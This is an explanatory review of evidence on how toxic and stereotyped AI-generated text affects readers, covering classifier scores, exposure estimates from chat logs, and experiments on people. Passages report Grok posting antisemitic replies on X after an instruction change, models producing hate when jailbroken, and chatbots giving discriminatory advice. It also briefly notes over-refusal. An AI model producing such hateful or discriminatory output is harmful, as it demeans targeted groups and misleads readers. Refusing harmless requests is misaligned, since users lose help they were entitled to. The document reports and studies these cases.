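# How much harm toxic AI-generated text does to the people who read it

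## What toxic text is and how harm from reading it is measured

Toxic text is writing that is hateful, demeaning, abusive or threatening. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce it because the human text they learn from, much of it from the web, contains insults. Since about 2020, developers have routinely tested their models for toxicity, usually by scoring the output with a second program. These tests count toxic sentences but don't measure whether a person who reads one gets upset, thinks worse of the group it attacks, or treats anyone differently afterwards. Psychologists and communication researchers study those effects mainly through surveys and experiments, and mostly with text that people wrote.

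### Toxic, hateful and stereotyped text

"You are an idiot" is toxic but is not hate speech, which attacks or demeans people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sex, as in "Nobody wants people of your religion here." Stereotyped text attributes a trait or a role to a group, sometimes without any rude words. "Women are nurturing, so the kitchen suits them" even sounds like a compliment. The categories overlap, since much hate speech contains stereotypes, but a tool that finds one of them will not reliably find the others.

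Wording alone often doesn't determine whether a text is toxic. In *FairPrism*, Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label 5,000 examples of AI-written text for content that stereotypes or demeans people by gender or sexuality. The labels distinguish mentioning a stereotype from endorsing it. In one example, a person objects to a stereotype by writing "I don't get why people say women should stay in the kitchen", and the model responds by explaining that women are nurturing. Training a model to avoid every mention of a stereotype leads to over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *FairPrism* also distinguishes statements about groups from statements about individuals, since "Women are terrible at math" spreads a stereotype further than "Sally is terrible at math".

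Some stereotyping appears only across many outputs. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, give the example of "he was a doctor". The phrase is harmless on its own, but a model that describes doctors as male more often than any other gender may do harm in aggregate. Each reader sees only a tiny sample of the model's outputs, so the effect of this pattern on readers is hard to study.

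Tests for stereotyping have also been poor. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined samples from four standard test sets and estimated that the share of items free of the flaws they had catalogued ranged from 0 to 58 percent across the sets. The title refers to an item that begins with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon, which its makers had classified under racial stereotypes.

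### How a classifier turns text into a score

A toxicity classifier is a program that uses past human ratings to predict how people would rate new text. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 for moderating online comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. The service also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and a few other attributes.

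To build a toxicity scorer, developers train a neural network on comments that annotators have labelled for toxicity. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, trained their version on 38 million labelled records, most of them English. The network takes in each comment as a string of bytes, reduces it to a list of numbers, and converts that list into one value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network until its values come close to the human labels. It can then score sentences nobody has rated. Users of the tool pick a threshold, often 0.5 or 0.7, and count everything above it as toxic.

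A Perspective score is harder to interpret than it looks. According to the tool's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, disputes this reading. Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real comment section.

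For example, a score that means "80 percent likely to be toxic" in the half-and-half collection corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. In a forum where one comment in twenty is toxic, if the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments equally well, the same score corresponds to odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17 percent.

Even if Jigsaw fixed the scale, the score would still only predict how people label a text. An annotator can mark a comment as toxic and forget it a minute later, and the training data doesn't record whether anyone was hurt.

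Readers also differ. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people with past experience of harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. One score per comment averages over them. Nor does it take account of the setting. Rauh and colleagues imagine a programmer who launches some faulty experiments and remarks that "they should all be killed", which sounds murderous once the sentence before it is gone. Perspective scores short texts in isolation, so it has no way to tell the difference. (It also makes errors that fall unevenly across dialects.)

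Toxic comments drive away only some readers, although driving people away is the behavioural half of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media when toxic posts were removed from their feeds, apparently because those posts had been keeping some of them there.

A toxicity score depends on the tool that produces it, and perhaps the clearest evidence is a rescoring exercise that Hartmann and colleagues describe. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing a new version, and when researchers rescored a standard set of test sentences, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49 percent, though neither the sentences nor any effect they have on readers had changed.

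Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Hartmann and colleagues discuss the likely replacements, including OpenAI's moderation service and open models such as Llama Guard, which takes its definition of harmful content from a written policy that the user supplies. This makes the definition easier to change, but the model still only classifies text.

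### How toxicity became a safety measure

The word "toxic" came to AI testing from the moderation of news comments and social media, where a commenter who leaves in disgust is an obvious loss. People then began applying it to what chatbots write. In 2016, Microsoft took down Tay, its Twitter chatbot, after it posted hate speech and denied the Holocaust.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, warns in its section on bias that biased output "could harm people in the relevant groups" by entrenching stereotypes and producing demeaning portrayals, but the section analyses only the model's text. A few months later, *RealToxicityPrompts*, by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), turned toxicity into a standard test. They split 100,000 sentences from the web in half, gave the first halves to five language models, collected 25 continuations of each,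 and scored these for toxicity with Perspective. When the first half was harmless, GPT-3 still had about a 50 percent chance of producing at least one continuation that scored above 0.5. The study did not measure effects on readers, but Gehman and colleagues checked the scores by reading 100 of the older GPT-2's outputs themselves. Their judgements correlated with the scores at 0.65, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

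Later papers adopted both the test and the assumption behind it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a DeepMind catalogue of 21 risks, includes toxic language because it "risks causing offense, psychological harm, and even material harm", but cites no study of readers for that claim. *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on a model of that name, treats even one toxic suggestion in a hundred as likely to be a serious problem for applications, but doesn't examine how that suggestion affects the person who receives it. By 2026, Hartmann and colleagues had counted 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models.

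This is understandable, because insults do upset people, the wording was usually hedged ("could", "risks"), and a company has reasons to keep slurs out of its product whatever psychologists find. But none of this work examined how large the effect on readers was. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, complain that much of the work on stereotypes in machine learning "simply presumes" a negative impact on the people concerned or on society.

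### From output to conduct

Toxic output does its full damage only if five things happen in order. A model produces the text (output). Somebody reads it (exposure). The reader responds, perhaps with disgust, shame or indifference (reaction). The response has a lasting effect, such as a colder view of a group or a sense of being unwelcome (lasting change). The reader then acts differently, for example by posting a slur, turning down a job applicant or dropping out of a discussion (conduct). Distress while reading is already a harm, even if the later steps don't follow. But any step can fail to happen, and good evidence for one is only weak evidence for the next.

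Measures of exposure need to distinguish unsolicited output, which is toxic text that a user receives without asking for it, from elicited output, which a user or tester deliberately draws from the model. A test that provokes a model can show what it is capable of producing, but not how often ordinary users encounter toxic text. Repeated exposure also makes harm harder to measure because readers may become desensitised, meaning that they react less strongly to hateful text. Desensitisation spares them some distress, but it may also make hatred seem normal.

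The harm a text does depends on who reads it as well as what it says. Some readers are targeted, meaning they belong to the group the text attacks, and the rest are bystanders. Rauh and colleagues note that a text can harm the people it is about even if none of them reads it. That harm has to come through the people who do read it, many of them bystanders, who may come to think worse of the group and act on those beliefs. Most of the tests that Rauh and colleagues surveyed concern harm to the people a text describes, while Perspective's definition of toxicity concerns text that makes readers leave a discussion, so a single toxicity figure can't represent both.

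Wang and colleagues, whose experiments used errors in image search, drew the most useful distinction for sorting the evidence, between experiential and pragmatic harm. Experiential harm is the distress, insult or shame that readers report on seeing the material, and researchers measure it by asking them how they feel. Pragmatic harm is a measurable change in a reader's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the group described. To measure it, researchers might ask readers how competent or likeable they think the group is, or give them a decision to make about one of its members.

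Both kinds of measure have weaknesses. Study participants who have just read a slur and can guess what the study is about may report more hurt than they feel. Attitude questions asked five minutes after a single exposure may miss a change that takes months to develop. Either harm can also occur without the other. A reader targeted by the text can be badly upset without changing any belief, while a reader who isn't targeted can come to accept a politely worded stereotype without feeling upset.

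### Reading the size of an effect

Studies use different questionnaires with different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the standardised mean difference, or *d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of exposed group} - \text{mean of unexposed group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how far individual people's scores typically fall from their group's average, and it is usually pooled from both groups. On a distress scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, if people who read hateful posts average 45.6 and people who read neutral ones average 40, then *d* = (45.6 − 40) / 20 = 0.28. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

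The effect size *d* can also be expressed as the chance that a randomly chosen exposed person has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexposed person. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that chance is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. The chance is 50 percent with no effect, about 58 percent for *d* = 0.28, and about 71 percent for *d* = 0.8. An effect of 0.28 is therefore large enough to matter across many readers but almost useless for predicting how any one of them will respond. Because *d* reflects an average difference, the same value could come from a slight change in everyone or a large change in a small minority.

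Any such figure is an estimate from a sample, and a confidence interval shows how far off it might be. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true value. With 100 people in each group, an observed *d* of 0.28 has an interval from roughly 0.00 to 0.56, which is consistent with anything from almost no effect to a medium one. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval narrows to about 0.19 to 0.37.

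A narrow confidence interval doesn't fix a flawed comparison. Correlational studies ask people how much hate they have seen and how they feel, and look for a link. Such a link may well exist because hate speech distresses people. But unhappy people may also spend more time in hostile parts of the internet, and people who have been harassed may notice and remember more hostile comments. Randomised experiments rule out the last two explanations by assigning people at random to what they read, so that the groups differ, on average, only in their reading. These experiments are less realistic, because no ethics board will approve years of daily slurs and the exposure is therefore usually short.

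A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into a weighted average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of the effects of hateful content on individuals and communities. Pooling makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct flaws in the original studies, and pooling correlational studies still shows only a correlation.

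A meta-analysis also can't include studies that nobody published. Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to reach journals while null results go unpublished. Suppose the true effect is a *d* of 0.1 and many teams run experiments with 50 people per group. At that sample size, a team needs to observe a *d* of about 0.4 to meet the usual standard for statistical significance. If journals print only the significant positive results, every published estimate will be at least about four times too large, and so will their average.

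The main defence against selective reporting is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. Others can then see if they later switched to whichever outcome looked best. Wang and colleagues, for instance, preregistered their first randomised experiment and part of a follow-up, and labelled a study of participants' written answers as exploratory. A public registration also records studies that are never published, though someone still has to look for them.

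## How often people meet toxic text written by AI

Chatbots have so many users that even rare toxic output could reach many people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026. A month later, PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Many people use both, so the totals overlap. If one in a million of OpenAI's weekly users received an insult from a chatbot, that would be 1,200 people a week.

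It is much harder to find out how often chatbots insult people. People can meet toxic AI text when a chatbot produces it unasked, when they request it, when a person or a bot posts it on social media, or when an ordinary answer contains a stereotype. Conversation logs give rough limits on how often it appears in ordinary chats, and a dated estimate of how many users ask for it. Researchers have also sampled the public posts of one chatbot, Grok. There seems to be no usable estimate of how often people see AI-written hate that others post from their own accounts, or stereotypes in ordinary answers.

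### Toxic text in ordinary chats

The best recent figures come from chats that users chose to make public. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude from share links, the latest from October 2025, and ran two classifiers on them. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 3.2 percent of the chatbots' messages, and the open-source classifier Detoxify flagged 1.6 percent. The tools flagged at least one chatbot message in 5.8 and 3.0 percent of conversations, respectively. Grok had the highest share on both tools (8.1 and 5.2 percent), and Perplexity, which people mostly use as a search engine, had the lowest (2.2 and 0.7 percent).

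Much of the flagged text is probably erotica and swearing, with hate speech a small part of it. OpenAI's service also flags sexual content, violence and self-harm, and Yan and colleagues set Detoxify's threshold at 0.1, far below the usual 0.5 or 0.7, so "flagged" covers a wide range of text. On Detoxify's scale from 0 to 1, the chatbots' messages averaged 0.0136 for obscenity and only 0.0010 for attacks on someone's identity.

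Roughly 1 to 3 percent of the conversations that Yan and colleagues studied contained flagged AI text but no flagged message from the user. OpenAI's tool flagged something in 9.4 percent of the conversations and flagged the user in 6.8 percent, so it flagged only the chatbot in 2.6 percent. For Detoxify, the figures were 10.6 and 9.7 percent, which leaves 0.9 percent. These figures give only a rough estimate of how often users saw toxic text they had not asked for, because Yan and colleagues did not separate requested from unrequested text.

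Even that figure is probably much too high as an estimate of unsolicited toxic text. It can include explicit stories that users politely asked for and faithful summaries of war reports that set off a violence filter. The subtraction also leaves out some real cases, such as when a user swears once and the chatbot responds with a stream of abuse. In all five services, more toxic user messages tended to go with more toxic chatbot messages, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. This is consistent with chatbots mostly following the user's lead, though it doesn't show who started.

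Shared chats are not typical chats. People may share a reply because it was outrageous, which would raise the rate of toxic text, or keep sexual role-play private, which would lower it. Older logs collected in other ways have somewhat higher rates. Yan and colleagues cite toxicity rates of 5.18 percent for chatbot messages in WildChat, whose users shared their logs in exchange for free access, and 4.12 percent in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website for comparing chatbots.

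Laboratory tests provide another check on how often models write toxic text. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) reports that 0.6 percent of responses from OLMo, an open model, were toxic on a sample of prompts from Gehman and colleagues' RealToxicityPrompts. Most of the prompts never led to a toxic response in 100 attempts each. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports a "toxicity probability" on non-toxic prompts of 2.58 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.67 percent for Mistral 7B, both trained to follow instructions. Without that training, both models scored above 20 percent.

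A toxicity probability of 2.58 percent may sound like one bad answer in 39, but in Gehman and colleagues' test a prompt counts as a failure if any one of 25 continuations is toxic. If the newer figure uses the same rule, and every prompt has the same chance *p* of producing a toxic answer, then

$$1-(1-p)^{25}=0.0258,$$

which gives a *p* of about 0.1 percent, or one answer in a thousand. If instead a few prompts fail every time and the rest never do, the rate per answer stays at 2.58 percent. The truth lies somewhere between, and in any case these are small open models, much weaker than the ones most people use in late 2026.

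Only the companies that run the leading models have the logs of users' conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model it released in September, includes a benchmark built from real conversations. OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models had handled badly and ran the test without the extra filters that protect the product. It warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic." OpenAI also writes that it monitors the same categories after launch. Those data could show how often users encounter toxic text, and publishing that rate would be more informative than another benchmark.

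### Toxic text on request

Some users want toxic text. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) audited the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, all from April to August 2023. OpenAI's moderation labels marked 3.65 percent of users' messages as problematic. Of all users' messages, 2.58 percent were sexual and 1.10 percent involved harassment or hate.

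Most of those users weren't abusing the chatbot. Zeng and colleagues checked 223 of the harassment messages that their list of hostile phrases had missed, and only 8.1 percent were aimed at the assistant. Most of the rest asked for racist jokes and stories or used a common template that asked the model to "say something toxic" as a member of some group.

Jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to break its rules, made up 0.43 percent of messages, or 0.35 percent after correction for false positives. The 6,403 messages flagged as jailbreaks contained only 2,199 different texts, so many users were pasting the same prompts.

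These shares depend heavily on who uses the model. Zeng and colleagues found harassing or hateful user messages in 0.54 percent of conversations with Anthropic's Claude 1, and in 7.21 percent of those with a small open model called FastChat-T5. Most of the variation between models appeared in users' first messages, before the model had answered, so the models were attracting different people or people were sending them different things. Zeng and colleagues warn that their rates come from a testing site and should not be used as estimates for everyday use. The data are also three years old, from a time when trying to break a chatbot was more of a novelty.

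Someone who asks for a racist joke will probably be less shocked by it than someone who asks for a recipe and gets the joke instead. They can still come to believe it or send it to someone else, so toxic text can do harm even when the reader requested it. Testers, annotators and moderators are a separate case because they read toxic text for work.

### From a failure rate to an exposure rate

Safety tests often produce alarming percentages because the testers are trying to make the model fail. The computer scientist Ashique KhudaBukhsh told ABC News that some models produced antisemitic text every time his team asked them to make an earlier statement "more toxic" (Guarino, 2025, *AI chatbots are creating more hateful online content*). This is a real weakness, but hardly anyone having a normal conversation asks for this, let alone repeatedly. In the same article, Meta objected to a different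 test, by the Anti-Defamation League, saying that people usually ask chatbots open-ended questions and don't make them pick from a multiple-choice list. Meta has an obvious interest in making this objection, but it is a fair one when estimating how often people meet toxic text.

The percentages rise further when a test allows repeated attempts. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, an attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. If a single attempt works 1 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 attempts will succeed at least once 63 percent of the time. This is the right measure for bomb-making instructions, where one success can be a disaster, but it is a poor guide to how often the average user sees insults.

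Converting a failure rate into a number of exposures requires knowing how many people attack the model and how often it produces toxic text without an attack. The example below uses one measured input and two invented ones.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations in which the user attacks (*a*) | 0.35% | Zeng and colleagues' share of messages that were jailbreaks in 2023, assumed to hold for conversations now |
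| Share of attacks that produce toxic text (*f*) | 40% | Assumed |
| Share of other conversations with unsolicited toxic text (*u*) | 0.01% | Assumed |

The expected number of conversations with toxic output, per million, is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \left[\,a f + (1-a)\,u\,\right].$$

In a million conversations, 0.35 percent, or 3,500, are jailbreak attacks. If 40 percent of those succeed, they produce 1,400 conversations with toxic text. The other 996,500 conversations add about 100, for a total of 1,500, or 0.15 percent. Mistaking the 40 percent failure rate for an exposure rate would give 400,000, about 270 times too high. Even 1,400 is a high estimate, because it treats every jailbreak as an attempt to get toxic text, and many people who jailbreak a model want something else.

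Adversarial tests measure only *f*, but small changes in *u* matter more than large changes in *f*. Halving the success rate of attacks removes 700 exposures per million, all among people who were trying to get the text. If the unsolicited rate is really 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, there are about 900 more unsolicited exposures per million. At 1 in 100, close to the lower of the two figures from the shared chats, unsolicited exposures reach almost 10,000 per million and far outnumber all the others.

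### Toxic AI text on social media

When a chatbot posts in public, people who never asked it anything can read its replies. The main example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which replies on the social network X when a user tags it. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered over a million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025 and ran the toxicity classifier Detoxify on Grok's replies. Detoxify flagged 366 replies, or 0.09 percent. Most of these were obscene or insulting, and Detoxify classified none as a threat or an identity attack.

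Three annotators then read all 366 and found that Grok had rarely turned toxic unprompted. Usually a user had told it to play a character, or it had copied the tone of a user who was swearing at it. In one case, Grok translated a message of sympathy about deadly rains in Nepal after a user asked for the translation to include curse words and be in the voice of Snoop Dogg.

The 0.09 percent is about a fortieth of the rate in the shared chats, where the same classifier flagged 3.7 percent of Grok's messages. Part of the gap must come from the threshold. Yan and colleagues, who studied the shared chats, counted a message as toxic if it scored above 0.1, a much lower bar than the Detoxify default that Migliarini and colleagues used. People may also ask for things in a private chat that they wouldn't ask for in front of their followers.

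A more serious problem with the count of zero identity attacks is that the sample covers July 2025, when Grok posted openly antisemitic messages on X. Migliarini and colleagues point out that X may have deleted the worst posts before the team could collect them, and they also sampled fewer conversations that month. Their rate is best read as a minimum for ordinary weeks.

Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI changed Grok's instructions over the Fourth of July weekend to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments, invoked Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that Grok's account announced on the evening of 8 July that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to block hate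 speech before Grok could post it.

xAI later blamed a software update. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traced the episode to a change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which brought back a set of outdated instructions affecting how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. Musk's own explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". These accounts are compatible, since bad instructions can make a model easier to provoke, but they leave open how many of the posts users had deliberately drawn out.

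The number of people who saw Grok's hateful replies is mostly guesswork, because xAI said the problem lasted 16 hours but gave no count of posts or views. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 of Grok's replies from the preceding spring and found that the median reply got 44 impressions (times it appeared on someone's screen) and no likes. If Grok posted 1,000 hateful replies during the 16 hours, which is purely an assumption, and each got 44 impressions, the total would be 44,000 impressions.

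That figure is almost certainly too low. A few replies get most of the attention, which is why Grok's replies in Migliarini and colleagues' sample averaged 39 likes although the median reply in the other sample had none. The antisemitic posts that made international news would have been widely seen on X, and people who don't use X saw them in screenshots. A total in the millions is quite possible. Outside such episodes, the median suggests that most of Grok's lapses go almost unseen.

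A smaller parallel came in August 2026. As IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026), users found a loophole involving the biographies on their X profiles and used it to make Grok post offensive messages. The one in the headline was a crude accusation against Musk, so it was abusive without being hate speech. For the users who set it up this was elicited output, but for everyone else who came across it, it was unsolicited. (Grok's other big controversy, over which two state attorneys general are suing several of Musk's companies according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), concerns sexualised images and not text.)

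People also generate hate with AI and post it from other accounts, including automated ones. This could be the largest source of toxic AI text that reaches people who didn't want it, and it's the one with the least data. Guarino describes Samantha Ettus, an influencer who advocates for Jewish people and Israel and spends a large part of each day blocking bots that send antisemitic messages to followers. Researchers quoted in the article say AI is making such hate more common, which is plausible because AI makes text nearly free to produce. But they give no rate, and the article doesn't establish that a language model wrote the messages Ettus received.

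It would be hard to measure how often people meet toxic text written by AI. Someone counting hateful posts would also have to work out which ones a machine wrote, and a short insult contains very little evidence of that. Even a reliable count would not show how much exposure AI had added, since people who post AI-written slurs might otherwise have written their own. Researchers can, however, count how often people use a public chatbot to harass someone. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 0.4 percent of requests to Grok were harassment, a category that included insults to Grok itself as well as requests such as making a person in a photo bald and obese.

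*Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) found that AI agents on Chirper.ai, a social network where only AI agents post, were more likely to write toxic comments after responding to toxic posts, but the readers there are not people.

### Stereotypes in ordinary answers

Stereotyped text is the hardest kind to count from logs, even though it may reach many people who would never provoke a chatbot. For example, a chatbot might tell a woman to request a lower salary than it would tell a man with the same experience. No toxicity classifier will flag the answer, because nothing in it is rude, and the woman can't notice the difference because she never sees the man's answer.

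Researchers have therefore relied on test questions. In *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025) gave three small open models 10,360 prompts asking for advice about everyday decisions. In one, a family doctor asks whether to refuse a new patient who has a stigmatised trait, and "yes" counts as a biased answer. The share of biased answers ranged from 11 percent for traits such as old age or being Asian American to 60 percent for traits that people tend to see as threatening, such as having HIV or being a gang member.

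The 60 percent figure counts both plain discrimination, such as refusing to treat a patient because they have HIV, and choices many fair-minded people would make, such as hesitating to hire an active gang member. Gueorguieva and Caliskan also tried guardrail models, which are separate programs that screen prompts for harmful content. Blocking the flagged prompts reduced biased answers by only 1.4 to 10.4 percent, depending on the model, and the guardrails often failed to identify bias as the problem.

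As with jailbreaks, this failure rate comes from prompts written to bring out the failure. Estimating how often people see such answers would also require knowing what share of real users ask for advice about people in these groups, which nobody seems to have measured. But unlike someone attempting a jailbreak, a manager who asks whether to hire someone with a criminal record is asking sincerely. Such questions could be fairly common, and the manager may act on the answer.

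Research on AI-written stories and descriptions has the same gap. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) had GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2 write about people of different genders and sexualities. The portrayals of bisexual and nonbinary people were more negative than the others and focused on the hardships in their lives. Ostrow and Lopez ran the tests in August 2024 and predicted that later models would do the same, but the models they tested are now several generations old and the prediction needs checking. They also measured how negative the portrayals were, not how many readers come across them.

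A company with access to real conversations could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of users' questions, changing only the group mentioned in each (from a daughter to a son, for example), running both versions, and counting how often the advice changed in a way the facts didn't justify. The result would be close to an exposure rate because the sample would come from questions people had really asked.

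## Experiments on people shown biased AI output

To measure how biased output affects readers, researchers have to show it to some people, show harmless output to others, and compare the groups. Counting stereotyped answers only shows how many people might read them. Only a few teams have run such experiments. Most of them used politely worded gender stereotypes in short online sessions, so their results apply much more to stereotyped text than to slurs.

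### Stereotyped errors in image search

The most direct test of pragmatic and experiential harm used pictures instead of text. Photo apps use object recognition to label what is in each picture. Sometimes they label things that aren't there, so a search for "oven" may bring up a picture of a woman with no oven in it. The test appears in *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (2025), the revised version of the paper that distinguished the two harms. Wang, Bai and colleagues first asked 80 Americans which of 80 objects were stereotypically associated with men or women. More than half of the participants saw a stereotype in only 13 of the objects, including handbags and trucks. Nobody saw one in 18 others, including keyboards, even though earlier researchers had treated a model's tendency to find keyboards in pictures of men as stereotyping.

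For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 600 people to one of three pages of search results and asked them to imagine that the page was their own photo album. The software had mistakenly found ovens in pictures of women on one page, ovens in pictures of men (which goes against the stereotype) on another, and bowls in pictures of women (which is neutral) on the third. Participants then answered questions about who uses ovens, who tends to be the homemaker, and how warm and competent women are. They also reported feelings towards women, such as respect or pity, and filled in a scale of benevolent sexism (the protective, condescending kind). Finally, they tagged and captioned images, a task included because online workers like them often produce the labels that train other models.

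Wang and colleagues expected that seeing a page of photos of women wrongly labelled "oven" would make people more sexist on these measures, but they found no significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons. Participants held gender stereotypes regardless of what they saw.

The experiment could easily have missed a small effect, such as a *d* of 0.1. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 200 people, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.28 between two of them. With the correction for multiple comparisons, the effect would have to be larger still. Wang and colleagues suspect that such changes build up over years and from many sources, in which case no short survey could detect them. They may be right, but it would take longer studies to show it.

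Distress was easier to find. In a separate experiment, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found each kind of error, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). A follow-up with 300 people used more objects and asked whether the errors made them feel upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. The table gives *b*, the average difference between the ratings of two kinds of error on that scale, with its 95 percent confidence interval. A positive number means people rated the stereotype-reinforcing error as worse.

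| Stereotype-reinforcing error compared with | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral error (100 people) | 1.06 (0.64 to 1.47) | 0.18 (−0.23 to 0.59) |
| Stereotype-violating error (100 people) | 0.73 (0.31 to 1.14) | −0.16 (−0.58 to 0.26) |
| Neutral error (300 people) | 0.67 (0.55 to 0.79) | 0.33 (0.21 to 0.45) |
| Stereotype-violating error (300 people) | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.38) | −0.34 (−0.46 to −0.22) |

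In the first experiment, only women seemed to mind the stereotyped errors. In the larger one, men minded them too, about half as much as women did. The figures are in scale points, so the 1.06 is not a *d*. The ratings may also be a little high, because each participant rated several kinds of error and the questions were openly about harm.

### Distress over errors that break a stereotype

Men in the follow-up found errors that broke a stereotype more upsetting than errors that confirmed one (last row of the table).

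Clothing and cosmetics explain nearly all of this. Wang and colleagues marked 13 of their 40 stereotyped objects as wearable, such as lipstick and football helmets, and analysed them separately. Their coefficients imply that men rated an error involving a wearable object nearly a point worse when it broke a stereotype (lipstick on a man) than when it fitted one (lipstick on a woman). For other objects, men rated the two kinds of error almost the same. Women also rated the stereotype-breaking errors slightly worse for wearable objects, by about 0.2 points. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating, but the gap among men is large compared with other effects in these experiments.

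Wang and colleagues suggest that some men may feel they have to keep proving their manhood, so a picture linking a man with lipstick feels threatening. They also suggest that the ratings may reflect hostility to transgender people, since the errors involve a mismatch between a person's apparent gender and what they are wearing. The ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

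This is a problem for anyone who wants to use reported distress as the measure of harm. A developer trying to minimise distress would make the software especially reluctant to detect lipstick on men. That would suit people who dislike seeing men in lipstick, but it would make the software worse for men who wear it. Wang and colleagues argue that developers should give such complaints less weight if they stem from intolerance. But then someone has to judge which distress is legitimate, and a researcher who discounts answers they disapprove of is no longer just measuring distress. It seems better to report how upset each group is, whatever the reason, and to argue separately about which kinds of distress justify changing the model. Slurs are objectionable partly because they demean people, and distress ratings can't establish whether a text does that.

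### A humanlike chatbot that repeats a stereotype

A chatbot that states a stereotype outright is a stronger test of persuasion than a mislabelled photo, which doesn't assert anything. In *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues report four experiments with 2,774 American adults in which a chatbot stated stereotypes, mainly the false one that men outperform women in mathematics.

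Everyone in these experiments saw the stereotype, and the researchers varied how human the chatbot seemed. *Stereo-typing* (Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 990 people in which the difference was an animation that made the reply look as if the chatbot were typing it. The results can therefore show how much a lifelike design adds to a stereotype's credibility, but not how many people the stereotype made more sexist.

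Politically conservative women rated the maths stereotype as more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features, but liberal women and conservative men did not. In the last experiment, the chatbot asserted a gender stereotype that liberals are more inclined to believe, and its lifelike features had an indirect effect on liberal women. The proposed explanation is that lifelike features make the chatbot seem to have a mind, which makes it seem trustworthy, which makes its claim more believable. An indirect effect of this kind is weaker evidence than a plain difference between groups, because the experimenters randomise only the chatbot's design, and people who trust it more may differ in other ways from those who don't.

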